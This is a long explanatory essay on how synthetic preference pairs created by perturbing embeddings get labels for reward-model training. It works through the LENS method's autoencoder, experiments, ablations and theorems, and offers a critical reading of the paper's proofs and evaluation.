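# How synthetic preference pairs that exist only in embedding space get their labels

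## Why a pair of vectors has no label of its own

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains language models, the systems behind chatbots, on people's judgements of their answers. It depends on a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score. To create the reward model's training data, people read two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. The two responses and the mark form a preference pair.

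Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers look for ways to get more preference pairs from a small set. They usually have one language model write extra responses and another judge them. *Limited Preference Data?* (Tao, Du and Li, 2025) proposes LENS, a method that generates no new text. It makes new vectors by doing arithmetic on embeddings, the vectors that a language model computes from text. These synthetic vectors take almost no compute to make, but they have no corresponding text, so no reader can label the better of two, and training can't start without that label.

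### How people label a pair

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how annotators labelled some 40,000 pairs of responses for NVIDIA. Three to five annotators judged each pair independently. Each chose one of six grades, from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), and wrote a reason of 10 to 50 words. There was no grade for a tie, though an annotator could reject both responses as invalid. Annotators could search the web to check facts but could not use language models. On programming tasks, they also judged whether the comments made the code readable.

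The team then kept the three grades closest to one another, dropped the pair if those differed by more than two steps, and otherwise rounded their average. Pairs that averaged zero stayed in the published dataset but were not used to train reward models. Agreement between annotators was 0.89 on weighted Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. That figure is high partly because of the filtering, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

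Reward models are usually trained on one bit per pair because the common practice, as Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is to discard the strength of the preference and keep only its direction.

### From labels to scores

The standard way to fit scores to these bits is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised for ranking competitors from the results of their matches. Write $r_c$ for the score of the preferred ("chosen") response and $r_r$ for the score of the rejected one. The margin is $m = r_c - r_r$, and the model gives the probability that a judge prefers the chosen response as

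$$P = s(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}},$$

where $s$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts the reward model to make the loss $-\log s(m)$ small on average.

If the scores are 3 and 1, the margin is 2, the probability is 0.881 and the loss is 0.127. With equal scores, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is log 2, about 0.693. Swapping the label without changing the original scores makes the margin −2, the probability 0.119 and the loss 2.127. The slope of the loss with respect to the margin is $s(m) - 1$, which is −0.119 under the original label and −0.881 under the swapped one. The slope is therefore about seven times as steep when the label contradicts these scores as when it confirms them, so wrong labels can do more than dilute the right ones.

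A probability of 0.881 can mean that about 88 of a hundred randomly picked annotators would choose the first response. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give one set of assumptions under which this holds: every response has a fixed utility, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the differences between these biases follow a logistic distribution. Under this interpretation, a human label is the choice of one reader drawn from a population. A pair of vectors without text can't get a label this way because there is nothing for anyone to read.

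Sun and colleagues also explain why embeddings are needed. The public "arena" that ranks chatbots had more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, which is plenty for estimating one score per model. In preference data, a response typically appears in a single comparison, so $N$ responses come with only $N/2$ results, far too few to estimate a separate score for each. The score therefore has to be a function of features that responses share, which also lets the reward model score responses that nobody has compared.

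### From a text to a vector, and from a vector to a score

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector. Each layer then updates every vector using information from the positions before it. The last token's vector in the last layer can therefore carry information about the whole prompt and response. This vector, called the final hidden state, is the usual embedding. In the common design that Lambert describes, a small reward head turns it into a score.

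The language model underneath need not change during training. In *OR Else* (2026), for instance, the language model is a frozen Llama-3.2-1B, whose embeddings have 2,048 coordinates. The reward head maps them to 512 intermediate values and those to one score:

$$r(e) = w \cdot \max(0,\, We + b) + c.$$

Here $e$ is the embedding, and the matrix $W$, the vectors $w$ and $b$ and the number $c$ contain about a million trainable values. After three passes over 8,000 preference pairs, the head ordered 60–61% of those pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, so a reward head can be a rather poor model of the preferences of the people who labeled its training data.

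The formula multiplies, adds and replaces negative values with zero, so it returns a number for any list of 2,048 numbers. The list could be all zeros, random noise or the average of the embeddings of a recipe and a legal opinion. The calculation is the same whether or not $e$ came from a text.

Almost no vector in embedding space comes from a text, because a language model has a finite vocabulary and a finite maximum text length, and so can produce only finitely many embeddings. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that standard transformer models almost surely give different texts different last-token vectors. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, call everything between these isolated points a "hole". They study activation steering, in which a researcher adds a fixed direction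 to a model's internal vectors, and prove that the shifted vectors almost surely match no prompt. Because there are only finitely many embeddings, a point moved by continuous random noise also has probability zero of landing on one.

These proofs concern exact matches between real numbers. A hole can be very close to the embedding of an ordinary sentence, and the theorems do not measure that distance. So a synthetic point is not necessarily meaningless, and most methods for labelling it assume it is close to something with a meaning.

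An annotator cannot label such a point, because every step of the job (checking a fact, looking at the comments in the code, writing down a reason) needs words. A language model acting as judge cannot label it either, because its input is tokens. Nor can a complete reward model, which runs its own language model before its head. Only a head that takes vectors from this particular embedding space can score the point directly, and it extrapolates that score from earlier labels.

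### Two seed pairs and one synthetic pair

A toy example in two dimensions illustrates the gap. The first coordinate, $u$, represents the kind of question, from those that call for a full explanation (left) to those that call for a short answer (right). The second, $v$, represents the length of the response. Real embeddings have thousands of coordinates, and few if any have such a clear meaning.

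```
  v
  3 |   A+    S1                B-
  2 |
  1 |   A-    S2                B+
    +---1-----2-----3-----4-----5---  u
```

Annotators have labelled two seed pairs. In pair A, the prompt is a request for an explanation, and they preferred the long response A+ at (1, 3) to the short response A− at (1, 1). In pair B, the prompt is a request for a quick fact, and they preferred the short response B+ at (5, 1) to the long response B− at (5, 3). Moving both points of pair A one unit to the right gives the synthetic pair S, with S1 at (2, 3) and S2 at (2, 1). Because an embedding encodes prompt and response together, the move shifts the prompt slightly along with the responses.

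Now consider two reward heads. The gentle head returns $(3-u)\,v/2$. The steep head returns $k\,v/2$, where $k$ is $5-3u$ or −2, whichever is larger.

| Point | Human label | Gentle head | Steep head |
|---|---|---|---|
| A+ | preferred | 3 | 3 |
| A− | rejected | 1 | 1 |
| B+ | preferred | −1 | −1 |
| B− | rejected | −3 | −3 |
| S1 | none | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| S2 | none | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The two heads agree exactly on the four points that people judged. Both seed pairs have a margin of 2, so the loss on each is 0.127 with either head. But the heads rank the synthetic pair in opposite orders. The gentle head gives S1 a 73% chance of being the better response, while the steep head gives it 27%. Both heads fit the human labels equally well, so those labels cannot show which ranking is right. A label for S therefore requires information that the labels for A and B do not contain.

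### Where the label can come from

The label could come from five sources. An inherited label is copied from the seed pair, so S1 counts as preferred because S came from A. Blending mixes the labels of two points in the same proportion as the points themselves, so S1, which is three parts A+ and one part B−, would count as 75% preferred. Propagation infers a label from nearby labelled examples, here A+ at distance 1 from S1 and B− at distance 3. A teacher, which is a trained reward model, scores both points, and the one with the higher score counts as preferred. Decoding turns the two points back into something a person can judge, such as text, and a person then chooses between them.

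The first three favour S1 in the toy example. The teacher's answer depends on which head it resembles. Decoding is the only one of the five that adds a new human judgement, but people judge the decoded text, which may not match the point exactly.

### What such a label takes for granted

Each of the shortcuts assumes something about how human preferences are laid out in the embedding space. The most basic assumption is smoothness. Chapelle et al. (2006), in *Introduction to Semi-Supervised Learning*, state it for learning in general: if two points are close, their outputs should be close as well. For rewards one can write it as

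$$|r(e) - r(e')| \le L\,\|e - e'\|,$$

so that moving a point by some distance changes its reward by at most $L$ times that distance. The steep head is the less smooth of the two. Between A+ and S1 its score falls by 4.5, against 1.5 for the gentle head. A preference for smoothness therefore speaks for the gentle head and for the copied label.

It does not prove that the label is correct, because nobody knows the value of $L$ for human judgement. Each point of pair A moved by 1, so each score may change by up to $L$ and the margin by up to $2L$. The original margin of 2 is therefore guaranteed to stay positive only if $L$ is below 1. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, since even the gentle head fails to meet it and still preserves the order.

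Sun and colleagues need to assume smoothness to prove that a network fitted to comparisons approaches the true preference probabilities as the data grow. Their bound tightens more slowly when the embedding has more coordinates, and with thousands of coordinates it tightens extremely slowly.

Under the cluster assumption, points in the same dense region are likely to share a label. Chapelle et al. show that this is equivalent to assuming that the boundary between classes runs through sparsely populated regions. They give the example of handwritten digits, where a shape exactly on the border between a 0 and a 1 would be a very elongated zero, which people seldom write.

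Applying this to preferences takes some care, because a preference label belongs to a pair and "preferred" is not a fixed property of one response. In the toy example, A+ and B− are both long answers, but one is preferred and the other rejected, so a single cluster of long answers would have no single label. Density must also mean the density of real embeddings, because adding a thousand synthetic points to an empty region does not show that people's preferences are uniform there.

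When assumptions of this sort fail, the extra data can do harm. *Semi-Supervised Learning and Improved Generalization* (Mey and Loog, 2019), a survey of the theory of learning from labelled and unlabelled points together, includes a result for classifiers whose loss decreases with the margin, as the logistic loss does. Under mild conditions, there is always some set of true labels for the unlabelled points that would make a classifier trained with those points predict them worse than one trained without them. The unlabelled points in that theory are at least real observations, unlike synthetic points.

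The last assumption, that scores are comparable across prompts, matters only to some of the methods. The Bradley-Terry loss depends on score differences within a pair, so adding a separate constant to all the scores for each prompt doesn't change the loss, as Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *PerSPL*. In the table, the rejected A− scores 1 and the preferred B+ scores −1. Adding 10 to both scores in pair B leaves the loss the same but raises B+ to 9, far above A−. This doesn't affect an inherited label for S, which only orders S1 against S2. But a method needs comparable scores if it classifies a single point as good because its score clears a fixed threshold, or if it pairs responses to different prompts.

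## LENS: copying the human label to perturbed embeddings

LENS, which Tao and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2025, creates a synthetic pair by slightly shifting both embeddings of a seed pair. It keeps the annotator's label, so no person or model judges the new pair. Tao and colleagues defend keeping the label with two theorems and a check in which 93.9% of pairs kept their order, but most of their evidence comes from experiments on reward models trained with the synthetic pairs.

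### From one seed pair to several

Most of the experiments use Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. Tao and colleagues run each prompt through it twice, once with the preferred response and once with the rejected one, and take the final hidden state as the embedding. A seed set of 1,000 pairs therefore produces 2,000 embeddings of 4,096 numbers each.

LENS then trains a variational autoencoder on these embeddings. An autoencoder has an encoder that compresses a vector into a short latent code and a decoder that rebuilds the vector from the code. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder returns a distribution over codes, with a mean and a standard deviation for each coordinate, and the decoder must rebuild the vector from a code sampled at random from that distribution. The decoder therefore learns to return plausible embeddings for codes between or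 near those it saw in training.

The latent codes in LENS have only 16 coordinates, and the hidden layers have 64 units. Nearly all the weights are in the two layers that connect to the embedding, which have 2 × 4,096 × 64 weights, or about 524,000. This matches the size of 0.5 million parameters that Tao and colleagues give for their generator. For a single embedding $e$, the training loss is

$$L(e) = L_{\text{rec}}(e, \hat e) + \beta\, D_{KL}\big(q(z \mid e)\,\|\,N(0, I)\big).$$

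The first term measures how far the rebuilt embedding $\hat e$ is from the original. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It keeps the distribution of codes $q(z \mid e)$ close to a standard Gaussian, and $\beta$ sets its weight.

To make a synthetic point, the method adds Gaussian noise $\eta$ to a seed's latent code $z$ and decodes the sum:

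$$\hat e = g(z + \eta), \qquad \eta \sim N(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Each seed embedding gets several noisy codes. Tao and colleagues rank these by their probability under the autoencoder's learned distributions and decode only the top few. Codes near the mean are the most probable, so this selection removes those farther away.

The size of the noise is unclear because the paper's appendix gives 0.01 as the variance in one place and as the standard deviation in another. The example run in the README of the official code, deeplearning-wisc's *VAE Sample Augmentation and Reward Model Training Pipeline (Minimal Reproducible)*, uses a standard deviation of 0.01. In 16 dimensions, noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ has a typical length of about $4\sigma$, so a code moves by about 0.4 if 0.01 is the variance and about 0.04 if it is the standard deviation. Both shifts are small compared with the distance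 of a random standard Gaussian code from the origin, which is about 4.

Even without noise, a synthetic point would differ from its seed by whatever the autoencoder failed to preserve. The decoder starts from 16 numbers, so everything it can produce lies on a surface of at most 16 dimensions inside the 4,096-dimensional space. Real embeddings generally lie off that surface.

Finally, LENS trains the reward head, a network with 256 hidden units, on the real and synthetic pairs together. It uses the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, which weights synthetic and human-labelled pairs equally.

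### The autoencoder uses the labels too

LENS needs the label of a real embedding before it can generate synthetic neighbours, because its autoencoder uses the label to encode the embedding. Preferred and rejected embeddings pass through the same hidden layer, but each group has its own output layer, which computes the mean and standard deviation of the code.

If two responses had identical embeddings and an annotator, forced to choose, picked the first, the two output layers would generally still give them different codes, which the decoder would turn into different points. The reward head could then learn to rank these points even though the original embeddings are identical. The reconstruction term counters this by pulling both points back toward the same embedding, but only imperfectly.

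Tao and colleagues also add a term that rewards the autoencoder for keeping the two groups apart. The full loss over $N$ seed pairs is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[L(e_i^+) + L(e_i^-) - \gamma\, W_2(q_i^+, q_i^-)\Big],$$

where $e_i^+$ and $e_i^-$ are the preferred and rejected embeddings of a pair and $q_i^+$ and $q_i^-$ are their clouds of codes. $W_2$ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move the mass of one distribution to turn it into the other. For Gaussians with independent coordinates it has a simple form:

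$$W_2(q^+, q^-) = \sqrt{\|\mu^+ - \mu^-\|^2 + \|\sigma^+ - \sigma^-\|^2}.$$

The minus sign in the loss makes training increase this distance, and the weight $\gamma$ sets how strongly. In the main experiments, $\gamma$ is 0.1.

A rough calculation shows the size of the effect. If we ignore reconstruction and assume that the two clouds have equal standard deviations and means at a distance $a$ on either side of zero, the two Kullback-Leibler terms together add $\beta a^2$ to the loss and the divergence term subtracts $2\gamma a$, so the loss is lowest at $a = \gamma/\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, the means are 0.2 apart when $\gamma = 0.1$ and 2 apart when $\gamma = 1$. Reconstruction will change these numbers, because the codes also have to record what the responses are about.

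The synthetic points are therefore partly made to fit their labels. This helps the inherited label stay correct after noise is added, because the wider gap means it takes more noise to reverse the order. It also makes the agreement between a synthetic pair and its label weaker evidence than it looks, because part of that agreement comes from how the autoencoder was built.

### Which points form a pair

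An inherited label makes sense only if both synthetic points come from the same seed pair, because those are the two responses the annotator compared. The paper's equation for the augmented data is more generous:

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{aug}} = \{(\tilde e^+, \tilde e^-) : \tilde e^+ \in \mathcal{E}^+ \cup \mathcal{E}^+_{\text{synth}},\ \tilde e^- \in \mathcal{E}^- \cup \mathcal{E}^-_{\text{synth}}\}.$$

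As written, LENS pairs every preferred point, real or synthetic, with every rejected one. With 1,000 seed pairs and one synthetic copy of each embedding, that gives 2,000 × 2,000, or 4 million pairs. Only 4,000 of them have the same prompt on both sides. The other 99.9% have no human label to inherit.

In the toy example, the rule would pair B+, the short answer to a quick question, with A−, the short answer to a request for an explanation, and label B+ as better. Both reward heads score B+ two points below A−, so their loss on this pair would be 2.127. Training could remove the conflict by adding 4 to both scores in pair B. Every preferred point would then score 2 above every rejected point, and the annotators' order within each pair would not change.

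So cross-prompt pairs don't necessarily harm the ranking of responses to a single prompt. But they train the head to score preferred responses about equally whatever the prompt, though nobody has judged whether those responses are equally good. If one prompt has two terrible answers and another has two excellent ones, the rule ranks the better of the terrible answers above the worse of the excellent ones. Sun and colleagues argue for comparing responses to different prompts, but they propose having an annotator judge each such pair.

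Tao and colleagues probably don't train on the full set. Their experiments use two, four and eight times the seed data, or at most 8,000 pairs. Their first theorem compares each synthetic pair with "the corresponding" seed pair, as one would expect if both points share a prompt. But the sentence before the equation describes the wider rule in words, so the equation is not a slip of notation. The README lists a script that generates "noisy sample pairs" but does not specify how the script matches them.

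The README also doesn't make clear how many labels the autoencoder learns from, because its example run sets the number of samples to 50,000 and the training size to 1,000 without explaining which applies to the autoencoder. The paper describes 1,000 seed pairs throughout its main experiment. If the autoencoder learned from 50,000 labelled samples, the synthetic points would carry information from far more than 1,000 human labels. The example may not be the run behind the published results, since it uses other settings that differ from the paper's, including a divergence weight of 0.01 and a reward head with 512 hidden units.

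### The main experiment

The seed pairs come from two datasets of human comparisons. HH-RLHF contains pairs of chatbot responses that people judged for helpfulness and harmlessness, and TL;DR contains pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. Tao and colleagues draw 1,000 seed pairs from a dataset and test the resulting reward model by best-of-16 sampling, in which the language model generates 16 responses to each test prompt and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. A gold reward model, Skywork, then scores the selected response. The gold reward reported below is the average of these scores.

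The main baselines use synthetic text. The language model writes several new responses to each seed prompt, a trained reward model ranks them, and the best and worst form a new pair. Tao and colleagues use these pairs both to train the same small head as in LENS and to fine-tune the whole language model as a reward model. Two other baselines make vectors without an autoencoder. Direct perturbation adds noise to the embeddings, while Gaussian sampling assumes that embeddings follow a normal distribution and draws new vectors from it.

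| Method | TL;DR, seeds only | TL;DR, 8× | HH-RLHF, seeds only | HH-RLHF, 2× | HH-RLHF, 4× | HH-RLHF, 8× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LENS | 0.78 | 1.48 | 1.43 | 1.86 | 1.94 | 2.20 |
| Full fine-tuning, text pairs | 0.69 | 1.23 | 1.49 | 1.57 | 1.78 | 1.93 |
| Same head, text pairs | 0.78 | 1.11 | 1.43 | 1.51 | 1.62 | 1.73 |
| Direct perturbation | 0.78 | 0.79 | 1.43 | 1.46 | 1.32 | 1.46 |
| Gaussian sampling | 0.78 | 0.43 | 1.43 | 1.23 | 1.12 | 0.94 |

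LENS ranks first at every size on both datasets. With twice the seed data, it already beats the same head trained on eight times as much text. The paper's prose gives different figures for some of these results, such as 2.17 instead of 2.20, but the differences are too small to change the order.

The size of the lead over full fine-tuning is less certain. The 2.20 is an average of three runs with a spread of 0.12, which the paper labels a variance. If the 0.12 is a standard deviation, as is more usual, the lead of 0.27 is a little over twice the spread. If it is a variance, the standard deviation is about 0.35, which is larger than the lead. The paper reports no spread for the rival methods. The lead over the same head on text pairs is wider, at 0.47, and the pattern on TL;DR is similar.

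Results from other language models make chance a less likely explanation. At fourfold augmentation, LENS beat text synthesis on all six models, which had 2 to 14 billion parameters. The margin ranged from 0.09 (Gemma-2B) to 0.31 (Qwen-2.5-14B). With Qwen-2.5-14B, the score rose from 1.27 to 2.05.

LENS also needs much less compute than generating text. For eightfold augmentation of HH-RLHF, synthesis took 0.2 hours on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor, compared with 3.6 hours for text generation. Total running time fell from 5.2 hours to 0.4. The paper calls its model 16,000 times smaller because the generator has 0.5 million parameters and the language model that writes the text has 8 billion. That ratio leaves out the 8-billion-parameter model that LENS needs for its embeddings. The omission matters little when the same model also writes the responses that the head will score,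 because it computes their embeddings as it writes, as Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reusing Embeddings*. A service that scores text from elsewhere would have to run the large model first.

### Where the gain comes from

Copying a label to a nearby point explains little of the improvement. Direct perturbation, the simplest way to do this, raises the score on HH-RLHF from 1.43 to at most 1.46. With Gaussian sampling, the head gets steadily worse as the number of synthetic pairs grows, so adding more labelled vectors is not enough to improve it.

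Tao and colleagues run ablations that change one part of LENS at a time, and the results suggest that the autoencoder's use of the labels matters. Each ablation starts from 1,000 HH-RLHF seed pairs with fourfold augmentation. With the seeds alone, the head scores 1.43.

| Part of LENS | Setting | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| Layers for preferred and rejected embeddings | all shared | 1.47 |
| | only the output layers separate | 1.96 |
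| | encoders and decoders separate | 1.35 |
| Noise | 0.001 | 1.63 |
| | 0.01 | 1.96 |
| | 1.0 | 1.51 |
| Weight $\beta$ | 0.1 | 1.48 |
| | 0.5 | 1.88 |
| | 1.0 | 1.96 |
| | 2.0 | 1.93 |
| | 5.0 | 1.23 |

When all layers are shared, the encoder treats preferred and rejected embeddings alike, and the label enters only through the divergence term. The score is then 1.47, which is 0.04 above the score with the seeds alone. In its best configuration, LENS gains 0.53, so 0.49 of that gain depends on the separate output layers. Fully separate networks do worse than no augmentation, possibly because the two decoders leave different traces in their outputs. The reward head could then learn to recognise which decoder produced an embedding, which would not help it score real responses.

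The head trained with LENS picks responses with higher gold rewards on the test prompts, and this gain doesn't come from label leakage in the usual sense, where a model looks good only because it has seen the test answers. The 16 candidates for each test prompt are real responses with no labels to leak, and their embeddings never pass through the autoencoder. The head must therefore have learned something that carries over to these responses.

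A more plausible explanation is that LENS simplifies the seed pairs. The reward head has about a million weights and only 1,000 human comparisons to learn from, so it can easily fit chance patterns in the sample. A synthetic copy keeps only what fits into 16 numbers, and the autoencoder's training favours features that tend to differ between preferred and rejected responses. The head therefore trains on each seed pair again with much of the irrelevant detail removed. The noise results fit this account, because the score still rises by 0.20 at the lowest setting, where the codes barely change. This suggests that passing the seeds through the autoencoder helps even with little noise.

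The published runs cannot confirm this explanation. A direct test would train the head on reconstructed seeds without noise, or compare LENS with a head that has stronger protection against overfitting. The closest experiment trained a head on synthetic pairs alone. It did worse than training on real and synthetic pairs together, which scored 1.96, but the text does not give the score for synthetic pairs alone. That run would still depend on human labels, through both the autoencoder and the labels the synthetic pairs inherit.

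More separation helps only up to a point. Raising the divergence weight $\gamma$ from 0 to 0.1 improved the reward model, but weights of 0.5 and 1.0 made it worse. Tao and colleagues suspect that the synthetic pairs become too easy. This is plausible, because a pair that the reward model already ranks correctly by a large margin adds almost nothing to training. The reward model also scores badly when $\beta$ is 0.1 or 5, possibly for a related reason. By the rough calculation above, lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 separates the means as much as raising $\gamma$ to 1, while raising $\beta$ to 5 leaves them only 0.04 apart. But $\beta$ also controls how much detail the codes retain, so separation may not fully explain these results.

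Tao and colleagues call latent synthesis "both more robust and more effective" than text synthesis, but their ablations support "more effective" better than "more robust". When Tao and colleagues varied the temperature of the text generator, which controls how random its responses are, scores ranged from 1.63 to 1.78. Varying $\beta$ alone moved LENS between 1.23 and 1.96. Several of the settings in the table score below 1.78, the score of full fine-tuning on text at the same size, and anyone applying LENS to new data would have to find good settings again.

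LENS is not a substitute for collecting more human labels. With 100 seed pairs, fourfold augmentation raised the gold reward from 0.68 to 0.93, but 1,000 human-labelled pairs without augmentation reached 1.43.

### What the comparison can show

The text pairs relied on far more human labels than LENS did. The reward model that ranked them was trained on the complete training sets, with over 100,000 samples for each dataset, while LENS had 1,000 seed pairs. The new texts also came from the same language model that wrote the test candidates, so the competing models were trained on the kind of response they later scored in the test. LENS won despite these advantages, which makes its result more impressive. The result is also harder to interpret, because the two approaches differ in the points they add, the source of the labels and, for full fine-tuning, the part of the model that is trained.

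Three other baselines allow a fairer comparison of labels, because they add text without using the larger set of human comparisons. In self-rewarding, the language model judges its own responses, and the score on HH-RLHF rises from 1.49 to 1.77 at eightfold augmentation. In self-evolved learning, the reward model ranks new responses for its own further training, and the score reaches 1.63. IPO uses the likelihood the language model assigns to each response, and the score falls to 1.32. LENS scores 2.20, and its lead over each of these methods is wider than its lead over full fine-tuning.

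All of these scores depend on the gold reward model. Researchers often use one because human evaluation is slow and commercial AI judges cost money. Sun, Shen and colleagues also use one, but their gold model both labels the training pairs and scores the results, so training and testing reflect the same preferences. In LENS, people labelled the seeds, while the gold model, Skywork, scores the results. A reward model could therefore match the HH-RLHF annotators more closely and still score lower under Skywork. This could partly explain why the text pairs did poorly, since their teacher was trained to imitate those annotators.

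Other models labelled most of Skywork's training data. According to *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), people labelled 13,930 of the 81,973 training pairs (17%), the reward model ArmoRM labelled 59,539, and GPT-4 labelled the remaining 8,504. Tao and colleagues do not specify which version of Skywork they used. The smaller version starts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which also supplies the embeddings for LENS, so it and LENS may share blind spots. The text-based rivals use that language model too, so this would not obviously favour LENS over them.

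*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the second release of the original Skywork models scored 62.2 (8 billion parameters) and 63.6 (27 billion) on PPE Preference, a benchmark of real human preferences where random guessing would score about 50. The same models scored 93.1 and 94.3 on RewardBench, the older standard test. No model could score 100 on PPE Preference because people disagree with one another, but a model that scores in the low sixties is still a loose substitute for human judgement.

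Because Skywork was trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, the difference between two of its scores can be converted into the probability that people prefer the higher-scoring response. For a single pair of responses, the 0.77 gain that LENS makes on HH-RLHF would correspond to a probability of 68%, and its 0.27 lead over full fine-tuning would correspond to 57%. These probabilities are only Skywork's predictions, and Skywork often predicts human choices incorrectly.

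The difficulty shows in one of the paper's examples, a Reddit post in which a high-school student wants to invite a girl to a movie but keeps losing courage. The reward model trained with LENS chose a summary with a gold reward of 3.4, and the one trained on seeds alone chose a summary with −0.3. The second summary is clumsier and refers to "N girl", but it mentions an awkward earlier encounter that the first leaves out. The gap of 3.7 corresponds to a 98% chance that a reader prefers the first. Some readers might well prefer the second, but no one asked readers to compare the two.

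The comparison does not report how often each reward model agrees with human annotators. That would be a more direct test of whether the synthetic pairs bring the head's preferences closer to those of the people whose labels were copied to them. Tao and colleagues could have measured this agreement on the HH-RLHF test set, which has human labels. They already use 10,000 samples from it to estimate a constant in their theory.

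Tao and colleagues used GPT-4 as a second judge. They took 1,000 further HH-RLHF prompts, had the language model write 16 responses to each, and fine-tuned it on the responses that a reward model ranked first. They did this once with a reward model trained on text pairs and once with one trained by LENS, both at fourfold augmentation. GPT-4 preferred the model tuned with LENS in 61% of comparisons and the other in 39%.

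This comparison supports the main result, though the baseline was probably not the strongest one available. The paper reports gold rewards of 1.62 for the baseline and 1.96 for LENS. The small head also scored 1.62 on text pairs, while full fine-tuning scored 1.78. GPT-4 is also not fully independent of Skywork, since about a tenth of Skywork's training labels came from GPT-4.

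## Does the LENS proof show that copied labels stay correct?

No, Tao and colleagues prove only that a synthetic pair keeps the order of its seed pair if the shift is small enough, and they don't report the constants that would show how small it has to be. In a separate theorem, they try to prove that adding synthetic pairs makes a reward model more accurate, but that proof wrongly reverses an inequality. With their own measured constants, the corrected step supports the claim only for datasets of up to 65 seed pairs, and their main experiment used 1,000.

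### How far the margin can fall

Theorem 1 compares the margin that an ideal reward head $r^*$ gives a synthetic pair with the margin it gives the seed pair. Among all heads of the same design, $r^*$ has the lowest Bradley-Terry loss on the whole population of preference pairs, not just on the pairs in the dataset.

The proof makes three assumptions. First, the ideal head is smooth, meaning that moving an embedding by a distance $D$ changes its score by at most $L_r D^\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 1$, this is the smoothness condition from the toy example. Second, the decoder $g$ is smooth, meaning that moving a latent code by some distance moves the decoded embedding by at most $L_g$ times that distance. Third, decoding any embedding's latent code without noise returns a point within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original embedding.

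Suppose the noise $\eta$ added to a code $z$ has length at most $t$. The synthetic point $\hat e = g(z+\eta)$ is then no farther from its seed $e$ than the effect of the noise plus the reconstruction error:

$$\|\hat e - e\| \le \|g(z+\eta) - g(z)\| + \|g(z) - e\| \le L_g t + \epsilon.$$

By the smoothness of $r^*$, each of the two scores changes by at most $L_r (L_g t + \epsilon)^\alpha$. In the worst case the preferred point loses that much and the rejected point gains it. If $m$ is the seed margin and $\hat m$ the synthetic one, then

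$$\hat m \ge m - 2L_r (L_g t + \epsilon)^\alpha.$$

So the synthetic pair keeps its order whenever the seed margin is larger than the subtracted term.

Gaussian noise has no maximum length, so Tao and colleagues choose a radius $t$ that the noise exceeds only with small probability. For a code with $d$ coordinates and a failure probability of $\delta$, they use

$$t = \sigma\sqrt{d + 2\sqrt{d \ln(4/\delta)} + 2\ln(4/\delta)}.$$

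With 16 coordinates and 95% confidence, $\ln(4/\delta)$ is 4.38 and the sum under the outer root is 41.5. The radius is therefore 6.44 times the standard deviation $\sigma$, which is 0.64 if the paper's 0.01 is the variance of the noise and 0.064 if it is the standard deviation.

The 95% applies to one synthetic pair at a time. Dividing $\delta$ by 7,000 covers all 7,000 synthetic pairs of an eightfold run at once and raises the radius only modestly, to 8.46 standard deviations. The noise is not the main difficulty with the theorem.

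### The missing constants

To apply the theorem to actual synthetic pairs, one would have to fill in every quantity in the bound.

| Quantity | What the theorem needs | What Tao and colleagues report |
|---|---|---|
| Noise radius $t$ | a 95% limit | 0.064 or 0.64, from their formula |
| Smoothness of the decoder, $L_g$ | an upper limit | no value |
| Smoothness of the ideal head, $L_r$ and $\alpha$ | upper limit for $L_r$, value of $\alpha$ | no values |
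| Reconstruction error $\epsilon$ | the largest distance for any embedding | an average squared error of 0.83 |
| Seed margin $m$ | the margin of the pair in question | an average of 2.86 |

Tao and colleagues argue that the smoothness assumptions are reasonable because neural networks of bounded size with bounded weights are continuous. That shows only that finite $L_r$ and $L_g$ exist, but whether a copied label stays correct depends on how large these constants are.

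A rough calculation, with $\alpha = 1$ and the noise ignored, shows how small $L_r$ must be for the bound to stay positive on a pair with a margin of 2.86. If the reported 0.83 is the average squared distance between whole vectors, the typical distance is 0.91 and $L_r$ must be below 1.57. But software usually averages squared errors over the coordinates of a vector. If the 0.83 was computed that way, the typical distance over 4,096 coordinates is about 58 and $L_r$ must be below 0.025. The paper's formula fits the first reading, but its name for the quantity, "mean squared error", fits the second. Both limits are too generous because the theorem needs the largest error, not a typical one.

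The toy example shows how loose such a bound can be. Between pair A and its synthetic copy S, $L_r$ is about 1.8 for the gentle head and about 4.6 for the steep one. The theorem therefore guarantees S a margin of at least −1.6 under the gentle head and −7.2 under the steep one. Both bounds are negative, so the theorem does not establish whether S keeps the order of A under either head.

The LENS proof also doesn't involve the annotator's judgment. If the ideal head $r^*$ ranks a seed pair against its human label, a small enough shift preserves that disagreement. The proof therefore guarantees that such a shift preserves $r^*$'s ordering, which matches the copied label only if $r^*$ agrees with the human label on the seed pair.

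### The check with a larger reward head

Tao and colleagues also tested directly whether pairs keep their order. They trained a reward head on 100,000 HH-RLHF pairs, treated it as the ideal head, and used it to score seed pairs and synthetic pairs. It found that 93.9% of pairs kept their order. The average margin was slightly smaller for the synthetic pairs (2.64) than for the seeds (2.86). By the Bradley-Terry formula, these margins correspond to a 93.3% and a 94.6% chance that a judge prefers the first response.

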